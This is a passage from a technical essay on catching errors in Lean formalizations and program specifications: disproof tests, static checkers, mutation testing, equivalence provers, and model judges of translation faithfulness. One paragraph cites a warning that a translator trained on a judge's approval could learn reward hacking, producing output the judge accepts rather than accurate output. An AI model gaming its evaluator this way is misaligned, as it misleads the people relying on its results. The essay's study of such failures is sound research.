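One of its disproofs concerns a 1974 Putnam problem about five points on a circle of radius 1. Contestants had to prove that the sum of the distances between the points is largest exactly when they form a regular pentagon. The Lean version defined a regular pentagon as five points that can be visited in a round trip of five equal steps. If two points are at corner $A$ of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle, two are at $B$ and one is at $C$, the round trip $A, B, A, B, C$ has five steps of length $\sqrt 3$,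 so the points meet this definition. Their distances add up to $8\sqrt 3 \approx 13.9$, compared with about 15.4 for an actual regular pentagon. Requiring the five points to be distinct fixes the statement.

Failing to disprove a statement is weak evidence that it is right. *Formal Conjectures* reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof ran ten times on a fixed set of 100 statements and disproved none of them. A later audit of the same set found four statements that were unprovable as written.

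### Contradictory hypotheses

A prover can test for contradictory hypotheses by trying to prove the theorem with its conclusion replaced by "false". If it succeeds, the theorem holds vacuously. Certora's check for rules that no run reaches uses the same idea. Such a proof would have taken only a few lines to catch the faulty CombiBench problem about periodic words.

Trying to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses can also fail because of a single degenerate case. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an olympiad inequality about increasing positive numbers $a_1 < a_2 < \dots < a_n$, with $a_{n+1} = a_1$ as shorthand for wrapping around to the first term. The Lean version numbers the terms from 0 to $n$ and requires both that the whole list be strictly increasing and that $a_n = a_0$. These conditions contradict each other for every $n \ge 1$. But the statement printed in the paper also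 allows $n = 0$. The list then has one entry and both conditions hold, so the hypotheses alone don't imply a contradiction.

A tester can avoid this problem by adding the intended range of $n$ before trying to prove "false". A tester can also write down an example that satisfies all the hypotheses and is large enough to be interesting. Anyone who tried to find three numbers for this inequality would have noticed the mistake immediately.

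### Special cases and facts about definitions

A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists with $4k$ rows for every positive whole number $k$. They have proved this for every $k$ below 167, the first open case. *Formal Conjectures* recommends stating proven cases like these next to the conjecture. If a prover then disproves one of them, something is wrong with the formal definitions.

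The collection also asks contributors to supply proved facts about each new definition. Such facts can help reveal mistakes like one the collection used to contain. A group has *polynomial growth* if, for some finite set of generators and some constants $C$ and $d$, the number of elements that one can write using at most $n$ generators or their inverses is at most $C n^d$. The Lean definition required this bound for every natural number $n$, including 0. At $n = 0$ the count is 1, because only the identity uses no generators, but $C \cdot 0^d$ is 0 unless $d = 0$. The definition therefore forced $d$ to be 0, which limits the group to at most $C$ elements, so only finite groups had polynomial growth under this definition.

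Trying to prove that the integers have polynomial growth would have exposed the mistake. With 1 as the generator, the count is $2n + 1$, which is at most $3n$ for every $n \ge 1$ but exceeds $3n$ at 0. The trivial group would have been a poor test because it has polynomial growth under both the faulty definition and the corrected one. People can check their test facts by deliberately breaking a definition and recompiling the proofs. If every proof still works, the facts do not depend on the part that changed.

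*Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 test statements and 608 supporting facts about definitions, which together make up 36.4% of its statements. About 98% of them have proofs in the collection, many by Lean's `decide`. Tests, supporting facts and textbook results make up 81% of the statements from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, but only 19% of those from the Erdős problems. Part of the reason for the difference may be that a new sequence needs its own definition, while many Erdős problems need only definitions already in Mathlib.

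People also review every contribution, and AlphaProof checks submissions for mistakes before they enter the collection. Regular attempts to prove and disprove statements across the whole collection can expose errors that no test fact covers, including errors in the original source. The audit of 100 statements still found unfaithful ones.

### Deleting a hypothesis

If a proof still compiles after someone deletes a hypothesis, the theorem did not need that hypothesis. The extra hypothesis may be harmless, as in Erdős Problem 124, or it can mean that the conclusion is too weak.

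The exercise about groups with 312 elements is to find a normal Sylow $p$-subgroup, but its Lean version doesn't require $p$ to be prime. The easy proof sets $p = 1$ and never uses the number 312, so it also shows that *every* finite group has a normal Sylow subgroup of this kind. An algebraist would know at once that something was wrong, because some finite groups have no normal subgroups except the trivial one and the whole group.

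Before a proof exists, a tester can delete a hypothesis and search for a counterexample. In the problem about 997 points, deleting the condition that the points are distinct immediately gives a counterexample, so the condition is necessary. If the search finds nothing, the hypothesis may be redundant, or a counterexample may exist but be hard to find.

### Static checkers

In their audit of five benchmarks, Ammanamanchi and colleagues used programs called static checkers. For subtraction of natural numbers, the checker works like this:

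1. Lean parses the statement and works out the type of every expression.
2. The checker finds a subtraction $a - b$ in the natural numbers.
3. It writes down the guard, the condition that would make the subtraction harmless, which is $b \le a$.
4. It tries to prove the guard from the theorem's hypotheses, using Lean's built-in procedures for matching hypotheses, simplifying expressions and solving linear arithmetic.
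5. If no proof works, it reports the subtraction.

For $n - 1$ with the hypothesis $n > 0$, the guard $1 \le n$ follows easily, so the checker reports nothing. For $t^2 - 12t$ with $t$ between 1 and 6, the guard $12t \le t^2$ is false for all six values, so the checker reports it. Division $a/b$ has the guard $b \ne 0$, and a square root $\sqrt{x}$ has the guard $x \ge 0$. Another checker looks for variables that a theorem introduces but never uses, which often means that part of the problem is missing from the theorem.

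These procedures prove only about 60% of the guards that hold, so the rest produce false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and found 42 real issues and 13 false alarms. A real issue here means an unguarded operation, which doesn't always make the statement wrong.

To filter out false alarms, they gave a language model each warning with the surrounding code and asked whether a guard existed. Three of the four models tested classified about 82% of the labelled warnings correctly, but each dismissed between five and seven real issues. The fourth, DeepSeek-V3, dismissed no real issues but also almost no false alarms. Across all of ProverBench, filtering with GPT-5.2 cut the warnings from 427 to 277.

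The paper reports that this filtering kept every known real issue. That is hard to reconcile with the labelled set of 55 warnings from the same benchmark, where GPT-5.2 dismissed 17 warnings, seven of which were real. If the same proportion held for the 150 warnings it dismissed across ProverBench, about 60 were real. Newer models may do better, but anyone with time to read all 427 warnings is probably better off without the filter.

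Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend turning off `autoImplicit`, a Lean feature that treats an undeclared name as a new hidden parameter. Lean then reports an error for a mistyped variable name, which could otherwise compile and change the statement's meaning.

### Accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones

People can test a program's specification on examples by checking that its postcondition accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Both checks are necessary, because a postcondition that is always true passes the first and one that is always false passes the second.

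Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IronSpec*, apply the idea to the sorting specification that requires only ordered output. For the input [1, 6, 7, 2], it accepts [1, 42, 100]. A more systematic method is to start from the correct output, [1, 2, 6, 7], and change it in small ways, which is called mutation. Here are the results for the faulty specification, a partial repair and the intended specification:

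| Output for [1, 6, 7, 2] | Ordered | Ordered, same set of values | Ordered, same elements the same number of times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [1, 2, 6, 7] (correct) | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| [2, 1, 6, 7] (two entries swapped) | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| [1, 2, 6, 8] (one entry raised by 1) | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [1, 2, 6] (last entry dropped) | accepts | rejects | rejects |
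| [] (all entries dropped) | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [1, 2, 6, 7, 7] (last entry repeated) | accepts | accepts | rejects |

The faulty specification rejects one of the five wrong outputs, and the partial repair rejects four. The partial repair accepts only the wrong output in the last row, so without that row the test would not have revealed the remaining fault.

Checking a specification against correct outputs can show that it is too strong. Goldweber and colleagues consider a sorting specification that requires the output to be ordered and identical to the input. It rejects the correct output for [1, 6, 7, 2], but tests using only already sorted lists would miss the problem.

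Preconditions need the same two-sided test. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) gives the example of a binary search that must return the position of the first occurrence of a value in a sorted array, or −1 if the value is absent. The precondition must accept a sorted array and reject an unsorted one. The postcondition must accept every correct answer and reject, for example, the position of a later occurrence. One faulty postcondition in the example disallows −1, so it rejects the correct answer when the value is absent.

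Wrong outputs are harder to choose than correct ones because there are infinitely many of them. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) tries random outputs and then small changes to the correct one, since the wrong outputs that a specification accepts often resemble it. In *SpecRL*, a language model proposes plausible mistakes, such as a result that is off by one. *Verus-SpecGym* uses "hacks" from the programming site Codeforces, which are inputs that contestants designed to make each other's programs fail.

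Mutation can find mistakes that experts miss. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) applied it to a specification for finding the common elements of two arrays, which reviewers had labelled "strong". The specification rejected the wrong result [6], because 6 was not in both arrays, but accepted [4] and [5], which each left out a common element. The specification scored 0.6 out of 1.

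That method counts a wrong output as rejected when the verifier fails to prove that the specification allows it. But the verifier can also fail because the proof is too hard, which makes the specification look stronger than it is. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the verifier attempt two proofs, one that the specification accepts the output and one that the specification rejects it. If neither succeeds, the case does not count.

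Goldweber and colleagues also mutate the specification. If a verified program exists, their software makes the postcondition slightly stronger and reruns the proof. For example, an ordinary sort that passes the ordered-only specification would also pass a version that requires the output to be as long as the input. The developer learns from this that the original specification allowed outputs of other lengths, and someone then has to decide whether that was intentional. The software may miss a mistake that the program and the specification share. Using this method along with other tests, including small proofs about particular inputs, the researchers found ten specification bugs in six real verified systems.

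### Cases that nobody tried

All of these tests compare a statement with cases, facts and changes that someone thought of or a program generated. Misu and colleagues note that their method can't expose a wrong clause about a branch of a program that no test reaches. On one set of 120 Java methods, their five carefully chosen tests per method reached 98.7% of the branches but detected only 89.1% of the small faults that software had planted in the code. Some of the undetected faults may not have changed the program's behavior.

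In a task described by Li and colleagues, Maestro had to write and verify a program for push–relabel, a standard algorithm for finding the largest possible flow through a network. The specification treated a connection listed twice differently from the textbook definition. Maestro first wrote the standard algorithm, which passed all the tests, presumably because no test network listed a connection twice. The mismatch became apparent only when parts of the proof failed and Maestro constructed a network on which the program violated the specification. Maestro treats the specification as fixed, so it changed the program and, with Claude Opus 5, proved the new version correct. A human reviewer who saw the same network might have changed the specification instead.

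## Comparing independent formalizations

When two people formalize the same claim independently, one may think of a case that the other missed. A prover then compares their formal statements, $A$ and $B$, by trying to prove that each implies the other. If either proof fails, the point where it gets stuck shows where to look for a mistake.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, mention the claim "f is a constant function", which people could reasonably formalize in several ways. Here are two:

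```
∀ x y, f x = f y      -- A: any two values are equal
∃ c, ∀ x, f x = c     -- B: some c equals every value
```

$B$ implies $A$, since two values that both equal $c$ equal each other. To prove the converse, a prover would pick an input $x$ and let $c$ be $f(x)$, which is impossible if $f$ has no inputs. If $f$ is the function from the empty set to itself, $A$ holds because there are no values to compare, but $B$ fails because there is no $c$ to choose. The two versions agree in every other case. The failed proof raises a question both formalizers may have overlooked, which is whether this function should count as constant.

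A comparison should also reveal when one formalization omits part of the problem. In the 1983 olympiad problem, a version with both the inequality and the equality case implies a version with only the inequality. Trying to derive the complete version from the incomplete one should fail. But a prover that can solve the whole problem can prove the complete version from scratch, without using the incomplete one, and the two then pass as equivalent.

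### Any two theorems imply each other

Lean can now prove that 1 + 1 = 2 if and only if Fermat's Last Theorem holds, as Yu and colleagues point out. The proof of each direction reaches its conclusion without using the assumption. A prover can likewise show that two statements are equivalent whenever it can prove both, or disprove both, since a false assumption implies everything. A stronger prover can therefore prove more unrelated pairs equivalent.

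In *SemantEq*, Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) examined 104 pairs of formal statements. Both statements in each pair formalized the same exercise, but reviewers had judged them not to be equivalent. GPT-5.6 Sol, free to use any valid proof, proved that each statement implied the other for 43 pairs with one prompt and 45 with another.

The check still works for an open conjecture. The misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture is easy to prove, so it follows trivially from the real one, but deriving the real one from it would mean solving Goldbach's problem. The check also works for definitions. Neither version of "constant" is true of every function $f$, so a prover can't show that the two agree by proving each one separately. The same is true of program specifications, which are equivalent only if they permit the same input–output pairs.

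### Limiting what the proof may do

When a prover can already prove both theorems, the comparison has to restrict how it may prove them equivalent. The strictest restriction is to require *definitional equality*, which holds if two expressions become identical once Lean unfolds their definitions and computes. For example, $n + 0$ is definitionally equal to $n$, but $0 + n$ is not, because Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number and proving $0 + n = n$ takes induction. In *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), experts compared 200 machine translations of ProofNet exercises with the reference versions. They judged 70 equivalent, and only eight of those were definitionally equal.

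Liu and colleagues' own method, BEq, allows a few more steps. To test whether $A$ implies $B$, it assumes $A$ as a theorem and looks for a proof of $B$ that uses it. It first runs Lean's library search. If that fails, a language model attempts the proof using only eleven basic proof commands, such as applying a theorem or rewriting with an equation. BEq accepted 51 of the 70 equivalent pairs and none of the other 130. When Liu and colleagues allowed every proof command, there were up to three false acceptances. When they tested only one direction, there were at least 16.

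BEq+ replaces the language model with a fixed list of strategies so that its results are reproducible. It comes from *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper that introduced ProofNet#. A typical strategy matches the conclusions of the two statements and then tries to derive the hypotheses of one from those of the other. Across 65 combinations of models and methods, BEq+ scores had a 0.97 correlation with human grades, which makes BEq+ useful for ranking translation systems. But it accepts only about half of the equivalent pairs, so rejection of a single pair is weak evidence that the two statements differ.

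BEq+ also accepts some pairs of statements with different meanings. In one such pair, the reference says that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space lie inside disjoint open sets, while the candidate says only that sets with an empty intersection are disjoint, which is little more than the definition. For one direction of the equivalence, the proof script named the candidate, but the finished proof never used it, because Lean took the disjointness from the hypotheses and the rest from a library theorem.

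Yu and colleagues built 50 pairs of unrelated provable statements, such as $n \cdot 1 = n$ for numbers and $s = s$ for text strings. BEq+ accepted 94 to 96% of these pairs as equivalent. Such pairs are rare among real translations. Of 2,236 pairs that annotators had labelled inequivalent, BEq+ accepted two with its own strategies and 16 with help from GPT-5.6 Luna.

*AIProver* (2026) describes a simple guard that first tests whether either statement is provable alone and rejects the match if so. This prevents a special case of an easy theorem from being matched with the theorem itself. With a strong enough prover, though, the guard would reject every pair of known theorems, even when the two statements are identical.

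Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues instead inspect the finished proof. They allow only steps that turn one statement into the other:

- rearranging the logic
- rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" from the library
- changing variables
- weakening the statement in a few fixed ways, such as dropping one of two claims joined by "and"

For example, one version of a 1996 olympiad problem puts the factor 1/90 in front of a sum of sines, and another divides each term by 90. Two library equations about division prove the versions equivalent. Neither equation mentions sines, so the proof doesn't establish the olympiad identity itself. The rules apply to the proof regardless of which prover finds it, so a stronger prover can find more matches without making the test less strict.

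Yu and colleagues' evaluator, ACE, compares statements part by part. Under a single matching of the variables, the hypotheses must be equivalent, and so must the conclusions. The proof that the conclusions are equivalent may not use the hypotheses. ACE accepted none of the 50 unrelated pairs. By its definition, however, "if $n$ is even, then $n + 0 = n$" would match "if $n$ is even, then $n \cdot 1 = n$", because both conclusions are true of every number.

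| Check | Figures from | Equivalent pairs accepted | Inequivalent pairs accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definitional equality | Liu and colleagues | 8 of 70 | 0 of 130 |
| BEq | Liu and colleagues | 51 of 70 | 0 of 130 |
| BEq+ | Poiroux and colleagues | 48% of 1,142 | about 11 of 2,610 |
| BEq+ | Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues | 228 of 369 | 10 of 934 |
| SemantEq's own search | Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues | 242 of 369 | 0 of 934 |
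| BEq+ | Yu and colleagues | 61% of 787 | 2 of 2,236 |
| ACE | Yu and colleagues | 57–59% of 787 | 0.1–0.2% of 2,236 |

Every row below BEq uses ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 labelled pairs from Poiroux and colleagues, but the later papers relabelled parts of it and used different software versions.

SemantEq does better when a language model writes the proofs, certifying 330 of 407 equivalent pairs (81%) and none of the 104 inequivalent ones. The zero is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because SemantEq's earlier results influenced which pairs ended up in the inequivalent set. Most of the 104 were originally labeled "equivalent", and 88 were reviewed again because SemantEq had failed to certify them, though people made the final decisions.

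### When faithful versions fail to match

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, ran BEq on 183 pairs of translations that two AI judges had accepted as faithful to the same textbook statement. BEq proved the translations equivalent in all 46 pairs that used the same encoding, but in only 67 of the 137 pairs that used different encodings. Some of the other 70 pairs may contain real errors, but most are probably pairs that BEq's small language model could not prove equivalent, so treating every failure as a mistake would waste a lot of time.

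More computing time does not necessarily help. When Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave their search almost nine times as much, it accepted at most three more pairs. Many of the missed pairs require the prover to build a new object. For example, one version of a theorem states that 8 divides $n^2 - 1$ for every odd natural number $n$, and the other states it for every odd integer. To derive the integer version from the natural number version, the prover has to replace a negative $n$ by $-n$, which has the same square.

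People also disagree about this pair. The original annotators labelled it equivalent, while Yu and colleagues think the change of domain changes the meaning. Yu and colleagues dispute 340 of the 1,127 "equivalent" labels they reviewed, and Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues changed 102 of 471. A tool's agreement with human judges therefore depends heavily on who the judges are.

Comparison is harder when formalizers write their own definitions. If one represents a graph as a relation between points and the other as a set of edges, the prover first needs a translation between the two. The formalizers could agree on definitions in advance, but then a mistake in a shared definition would affect both versions. For the classification of finite simple groups, sharing definitions would remove most of the benefit of a second formalization, because the definitions are the hardest part to check.

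A mismatch between two formalizations can reveal that a paper's definition is ambiguous. Browning and colleagues found that papers do not always make clear which Fourier transform they mean. One definition is an explicit integral, and another extends the transform to functions for which that integral doesn't exist. For $\sin(\pi x)/(\pi x)$, the extended transform is 1 on an interval and 0 outside it. Mathlib's Fourier integral of this function is 0 everywhere, because Mathlib assigns the value 0 to integrals that do not converge absolutely. Two formalizers who chose different definitions would find that their versions don't match, and could then ask the paper's authors which one they meant, as Browning and colleagues did for unclear statements.

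### How much a match is worth

Suppose two formalizers each get 10% of statements wrong and a perfect prover compares their versions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If they make the same mistake in one in ten of those cases, 0.1% of all statements are wrong and go undetected.

Now suppose that half of each person's errors come from a cause that misleads both people in the same way, such as a Lean convention neither knows about. Then about 5% go unnoticed, fifty times as many as before.

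| | Independent errors | Half the errors shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 81.0% | 85.3% |
| Versions differ | 18.9% | 9.7% |
| Same wrong statement | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Wrong share of matching pairs | 0.1% | 5.6% |

The pair with shared errors disagrees only half as often, so a low rate of disagreement can be a sign of shared errors. Even with shared errors, a match lowers the chance of error from 10% to 5.6%. A real prover would also raise false alarms. If it certified 81% of equivalent pairs, it would flag another 15% of the statements in the first column, even though both versions were right.

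Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on them. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they stress that they examined only the independence assumption. Extra versions may still be useful, but the result shows that multiplying their failure rates together is not a sound way to estimate how often they fail on the same input.

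All 27 versions came from the same specification, just as formalizers work from the same text. Seven of the *Annals* papers omitted an assumption that their theorem needed, and two careful formalizers could both have copied the omission. A majority vote among three formalizers would be a poor idea because two people with the same misunderstanding would outvote the one who was right. A formalization project has time to investigate a disagreement, which a running system may not.

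Cost used to discourage people from writing several versions. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs cheap enough for people to experiment with the idea again. The easiest way to get more versions is to sample the same model again, but those versions are also the least independent. Poiroux and colleagues tested a method that groups a model's candidate translations by provable equivalence and picks one from the largest group. For 50 candidates, this takes 1,225 comparisons, each in two directions, and the results were no better than choosing the most common text. If a model tends to make a particular mistake, the translations in the largest group may well share it.

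Using two model families should help, but probably by less than it seems. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 had judged faithful, and they warn that this is not independent confirmation because different models' errors are correlated. They compared models as judges, though, and the errors of models used as translators could be more or less correlated.

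People and models seem to make partly different mistakes, since AI audits found errors in 11 *Annals* statements that mathematicians had written and reviewed. But the models were checking existing statements, not writing their own. The paper also gives one total for audits by two model families, so it's unclear whether the second family caught anything that the first missed.

A second proof assistant mainly protects against faults in the first one's kernel or library. It gives less protection against a formalizer's mistakes, because both systems may share the conventions that lead to them. Lean and Isabelle both truncate subtraction of natural numbers, set division by zero to 0, and read `f 1/2` as $f(1)/2$. Comparing an Isabelle version with a Lean version also requires translating between them, and *ITPEval* (2026) warns that a translated statement can compile in the new system while expressing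 a weaker or different theorem.

There seems to be no published experiment in which two parties formalized the same claims separately and experts counted the mistakes they shared. Even a small one would be informative. From the example above, we would expect about ten shared mistakes in 200 statements if half the errors have a common cause, and probably none if the errors are independent. Showing that the rate of shared mistakes is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 statements with no shared mistakes. Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion about programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that when the required reliability is extremely high, no feasible experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

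## Back-translation and model judges

Comparing formalizations requires someone to write a second formal statement. Back-translation needs only one, because the comparison happens in ordinary language:

1. A translator who hasn't seen the original puts the formal statement into ordinary language.
2. A person or a language model compares the result with the original.
3. If the two differ, someone works out whether the formal statement or the back-translation is wrong.

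Step 1 hides the original because a translator who has read it might repeat it from memory instead of reading the code. A model judge is a language model that decides whether a formal statement matches the original. Some judges compare the original with the back-translation, and others compare it directly with the code.

### What the word "minus" can hide

The misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture contains the condition `p + q - n = 0`, where all three variables are natural numbers. A fluent back-translation would read: "For every even number n from 6 up, there are odd primes p and q such that p plus q minus n is 0." A reader who compares this with Goldbach's conjecture will move n to the other side, get p + q = n, and approve.

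But with truncated subtraction, the condition only requires p + q to be at most n. Translating the operation in the code as "minus" hid this error, so comparing the two English texts could not reveal it. A clumsier translation, such as "p plus q minus n is 0, counting negative differences as 0", would have revealed it. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) describes this as a general weakness of back-translation.

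A translator may also repair a mistake without mentioning it. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) took 12,784 correct steps from mathematical solutions, altered each one to make it false, and had eight AI systems translate both versions into Lean. If a prover can prove the translation of a false step, that shows the translation is unfaithful without a judge. One correct step started from $3^x = 5$ and arrived at 45, and Kimina's translation model declared $x$ to be a real number. For the false version, which replaced 45 with 51, the same model declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the false step became a vacuously true theorem.

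All four specialized translators often turned false steps into provable statements, and general-purpose models did so less often. The experiment didn't cover translation out of Lean, but a model could easily make the same sort of repair in that direction.

*Mathesis* (2025) compared the two kinds of judge on problems from China's college entrance exam. Back-translation with an automatic similarity score reached an F1 of 0.65, and a model that read the code directly reached 0.85. F1 combines the share of accepted statements that are faithful with the share of faithful statements that are accepted. The direct judge accepted every faithful statement, but 27% of the statements it accepted were unfaithful. A similarity score is a crude way to compare two texts, so a careful human reader using back-translation would probably score higher than 0.65.

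### One attempt and 128 attempts

The miniF2F review compared a back-translation judge with people. Ospanov and colleagues used the pipeline from Herald's developers, in which one model turns the Lean statement back into English and another compares the English with the original. Lean experts checked the translations too. These are the results for the original test set:

| Translator | Attempts per problem | Judge accepted | Experts accepted |
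| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald | up to 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina | up to 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

With one attempt per problem, the judge was stricter than the experts. For at least 29.5% of the problems, it must have rejected a Kimina translation that the experts accepted. With up to 128 attempts, it accepted a translation for nearly every problem, so its results no longer distinguished the two translators, though the experts' acceptance rates for them differed by 28 percentage points. On the competition version of miniF2F, experts accepted 75.4% of Kimina's translations, and the judge again accepted 98.4%.

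The figures for 128 attempts are not strictly comparable. The judge's figure appears to count every problem for which it accepted at least one candidate. The experts looked only at the first candidate that compiled, which the judge may not have accepted. The difference between 97.5% and 62.7% therefore does not measure the share of problems for which the judge accepted a wrong translation. Measuring that would require experts to grade the candidates that the judge accepted.

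### Sampling until the judge is satisfied

Ospanov and colleagues suspect that the judge hallucinates more when it is given more candidates, but the same pattern can appear even if the judge's behavior doesn't change.

Suppose a system always translates 60 out of 100 problems correctly and always gets the other 40 wrong. The judge accepts 80% of faithful candidates and 5% of unfaithful ones, and decides afresh each time. With one attempt per problem, it accepts 48 faithful translations and 2 unfaithful ones, so 96% of the accepted translations are right. With 128 attempts, the chance that it accepts at least one wrong candidate for a given hard problem is

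$$1 - 0.95^{128} \approx 99.9\%.$$

The judge now accepts a translation for all 100 problems, but only 60% of those translations are right. These invented rates are close to Herald's actual figures. If the system instead gets 90 problems right and the judge accepts 65% of faithful candidates, the result resembles Kimina's. Most of the extra acceptances are then faithful translations that the judge had wrongly rejected. Repeated sampling corrects the judge's false rejections but also accumulates its false acceptances, which come from problems the translator can't handle.

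Real judges are less random than this, but they do sometimes grade the same translation differently. Zhang and colleagues took translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected and had it grade each one five more times. Of the four that really were wrong, two passed most of the time. If a judge reliably catches one kind of error, sampling can't get that error past it, but will still find the kinds it misses.

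Resampling until a judge approves can still work better than using no judge. In *CriticLean*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained models to critique Lean translations and tried three procedures on 50 problems, with people checking the results. Kimina's translation model got 38% right in a single pass, 54% when it retried until the code compiled, and 84% when it retried until a critic also approved. In a separate sample of 500 problems, the critic approved the first attempt for 12.6% and at least one of up to 200 attempts for 52.8%. Since it approved nothing for nearly half of that sample, the 84% probably covers only problems with an approved translation. If so, about one in six approved translations was still wrong.

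Training a translator on a judge's approval is also a form of selection. *FormaRL* (2025) warns that an inaccurate judge could lead to reward hacking, where the translator learns to produce translations the judge accepts instead of accurate ones. The damage seems small in one case, where *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a translator with rewards from one of the *CriticLean* models. Afterwards, that judge accepted 92.2% of the translator's miniF2F translations and people accepted 86.1%. On ProofNet, both accepted 69.4%, though not necessarily the same translations.

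### How many errors judges catch

Peng and colleagues tested judges on 250 faithful and 250 faulty translations. Chen and colleagues used 859 statements that experts had labelled.

| Judge | Test from | Faithful ones accepted | Unfaithful ones accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Peng and colleagues | 95.6% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Peng and colleagues | 95.6% | 17.2% |
| Best trained critic | Peng and colleagues | 88.4% | 14.4% |
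| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Chen and colleagues | 96.9% | roughly a third |
| GPT-5 | Chen and colleagues | 82.9% | just under a fifth |

Chen and colleagues don't report the last column, but it can be roughly calculated from their other figures. Gemini had the highest overall accuracy in their test, 85.8% against GPT-5's 82.5%, but it missed more errors than GPT-5. GPT-5 would have been the better choice for someone mainly worried about unfaithful statements.

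The 14.4% and 17.2% also make the models look slightly better than they are, because 50 of the 250 faulty translations didn't compile and Lean would have rejected them without a judge. If both models rejected all 50, the best critic accepted 18% of the remaining 200, and Gemini accepted 21.5%.

Newer judges also explain what is wrong with a statement. The one that Wang and colleagues trained names the type of error, locates it and proposes a correction. It scored an F1 of 0.88 for its verdicts, and 73% of its corrections were right. But a language model had inserted the errors in the test, and translators' own errors may be harder to spot. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) tested judges on pairs of nearly identical right and wrong statements and found that requiring two models to agree caught more of the subtle errors.

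### Textbook statements and human reviewers

Zhang and colleagues had two models judge translations of 227 statements from university textbooks. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each translation from 0 to 10, and a translation passed if it compiled and both models gave it at least 9. The researchers' translation agent produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed.

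Three people then reviewed 59 translations by Harmonic's Aristotle. The rule matched the human majority on 54 of them. LeanScorer, which uses a model to grade a statement part by part, matched the majority on 45, though it had reached an F1 of 0.92 in *Mathesis*.

Reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 Aristotle translations that passed. Aristotle made few errors, so this is limited evidence that the judges can detect them. The judges had passed two of the six compiling translations that most reviewers considered unfaithful. The researchers' agent made many more errors, so it provides a better test. An expert confirmed 67 of 70 translations that passed, and the three reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 compiling translations that failed were wrong. Extrapolated to everything the agent produced, these results imply that the judges caught about nine in ten errors.

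The reviewers made mistakes too. Checks in Lean later showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations:

- A theorem about series used the hypothesis `HasSum`, which for real numbers implies absolute convergence. The textbook doesn't assume that, so the Lean version leaves out series like $1 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 - \dots$. Both judges and two of the three reviewers accepted it.
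- A theorem omitted the hypothesis $a \le b$ and is false without it. The judges had rejected it.
- A theorem asked for an isomorphism between a group and the numbers modulo $2p$ under multiplication. No group has one, because 0 has no multiplicative inverse. The judges had rejected this one as well.

Reviewers also disagreed with one another. One exercise is to show that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the Lean hypotheses but not the conclusion. The three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2. A reader who takes `A⁻¹` to mean "the inverse of A" can miss the problem, as can one who reads truncated subtraction as "minus".

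Such disagreement makes it harder to say how good a judge is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of software tasks, found that pooling the labels of people who disagree often makes model judges appear to match or surpass those people. Zhang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by looking at the Aristotle translations on which two reviewers agreed. The two-judge rule matched those pairs of reviewers 93–96% of the time, and the third reviewer matched them 80–98%.

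### Judges and auditors

An auditor is instructed to look for errors and can test suspected ones, whereas a judge reads a statement and grades it. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine rejected translations with access to Lean and the textbooks, and had GPT-6.1 Sol check its findings. Among 69 rejected translations with human labels, this audit flagged 47 of the 57 that most labelers considered unfaithful and four of the 12 that most considered faithful. Lean confirmed two of those four as errors, namely the missing $a \le b$ and the impossible isomorphism.

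This audit covered only translations that a judge had already rejected, and the auditors could read the judge's objections. The best evidence about statements that reviewers had approved still comes from the *Annals* project, where AI audits found mistakes that experts had missed.

Extra reading material alone does not let a judge do an auditor's work. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the Mathlib definitions behind each translation, it accepted the same eight of 16 faithful translations as it had without them. An auditor can evaluate a definition at zero or compile a counterexample, which produces a result anyone can check. No published test seems to have compared one model in both roles on the same approved statements, so the size of the auditor's advantage is unknown.

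### When a judge's approval adds information

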